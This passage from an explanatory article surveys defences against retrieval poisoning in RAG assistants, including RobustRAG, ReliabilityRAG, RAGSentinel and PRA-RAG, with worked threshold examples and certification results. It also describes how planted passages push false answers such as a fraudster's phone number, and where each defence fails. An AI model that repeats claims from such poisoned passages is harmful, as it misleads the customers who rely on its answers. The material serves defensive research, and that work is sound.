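A random sample of 3,000 chunks would probably have missed the attack on the invented company. With 25 poisoned chunks among 200,000, the sample has about a 31% chance of including at least one. Reading the forum's 373 remaining unread chunks takes about 12 hours and is more likely to uncover related poison, but it doesn't check the other 39 sources.

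A low overall rate also doesn't mean that every question is safe. If an attacker plants five texts per question, as in the PoisonedRAG tests, 200 chunks are enough to attack 40 questions.

### Answering despite some poison

Because no audit can rule out remaining poison, some researchers change how the assistant uses what it retrieves. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey that sorts defences by stage, classes cleaning the collection as a retrieval-stage defence. The methods below work after retrieval and are meant to limit the influence of any one passage.

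Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call their method RobustRAG. Its keyword version has four steps:

1. Give the model each retrieved passage separately with the question, and let it reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
3. Discard keywords whose count is below a threshold.
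4. Have the model answer the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

The threshold is μ = min(α*n*, β), where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, the team set α to 0.2 and β to 3. Suppose the system fetches ten passages about resetting a printer password. Six lead to the answer "hold the power button", one leads to the fraudster's phone number, and three lead to "I don't know". Then *n* = 7 and μ = 1.4, so the system keeps "power button", which has a count of six, and drops the phone number, which has a count of only one.

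With these settings, the filter can remove keywords only if at least six passages produce useful answers. If only five do, the threshold is 1 and the filter keeps every keyword, including the fraudster's number.

A second version of RobustRAG works while the model writes. For each new token, the model predicts probabilities from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds them up. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so a single poisoned passage cannot overturn a large lead. When the lead is small, RobustRAG can use the token the model would choose without any passages.

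These limits allow proofs that cover every attack. In the simplest case, a multiple-choice question is decided by majority vote, and an attacker with *k*′ passages can add at most *k*′ votes to a wrong answer. If the correct answer leads by more than *k*′ votes among the passages that the attacker cannot displace, it wins regardless of what the planted passages contain.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten passages per question and one under the attacker's control. The table gives the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer would stay correct:

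| Dataset | Provably correct answers |
|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions | 26–36% |

In practice, the defence did better than these worst-case figures. With one poisoned passage, the model Mistral 7B answered 16% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly without the defence and 72% with the keyword version. When there was no attack, the defence changed accuracy little in most of the question-answering tests. It took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

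RobustRAG's guarantee no longer holds when five of the ten passages are poisoned. PoisonedRAG's main tests filled almost the whole context with planted texts, far more than RobustRAG can tolerate. The proof also requires the correct answer and the unpoisoned passages, so an operator can certify performance on test questions but not on a customer's question.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that the method assumes conditions that rarely hold in practice. Each good passage must answer the question on its own, the search must return many such passages, and the operator must have enough compute to run the model separately on each passage. A repair procedure split across three chunks, for example, fails the first condition.

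In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) criticise RobustRAG for losing information when it reduces answers to keywords or token probabilities. Their method also answers from each passage separately, but then has a small language model check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict each other, and the assistant answers from the full text of those passages. With ten passages, this takes 45 comparisons and a search through 1,024 possible sets, which a computer finishes in milliseconds. For much larger retrieval sets, the method works on random samples.

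If the contradiction checker makes no mistakes, the method keeps every harmless passage and removes every poisoned one whenever fewer than half are poisoned. With an imperfect checker, the proof holds only if at most a fifth are poisoned, and the chance of keeping a poisoned passage shrinks as the number of passages grows. But the proof also requires the checker's rate of false contradictions to be below 1/(2*m*), where *m* is the number of harmless passages. That limit is about 6% for eight harmless passages and 3% for 16, so the checker has to be more accurate when the system retrieves more passages.

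When two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG selects the one with higher-ranked passages. Shen and colleagues designed it with web search in mind, where search companies have spent decades making high ranks hard to manipulate. In a vector database, rank usually means similarity to the question, which an attacker can raise by copying the question into a passage. Xiang and colleagues avoid relying on rank for a similar reason. The invented company could instead rank by supplier and put the manufacturer's manual above the forum.

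Newer methods make related assumptions. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages whose internal representations in a separate model are far from those of the other passages. Its guarantee holds only if most passages are unpoisoned, and it assumes that the attacker cannot query that model. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the retrieved passages to limit how far poison can shift their overall meaning. It aims to minimize attack success while meeting a set minimum accuracy, so a system can't score well by refusing every question. It mainly addresses false texts, not injected instructions.

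A majority vote among passages is little use when few people have written about the subject. If one honest forum post describes a rare printer fault and an attacker adds two posts that agree with each other, the majority is wrong. Counting each account once would stop an attacker from outvoting others by posting more from the same account, but an attacker with several accounts could still do it. For answers that could cost a customer money, the company could require support from two independent sources and pass the question to an employee when there is only one.
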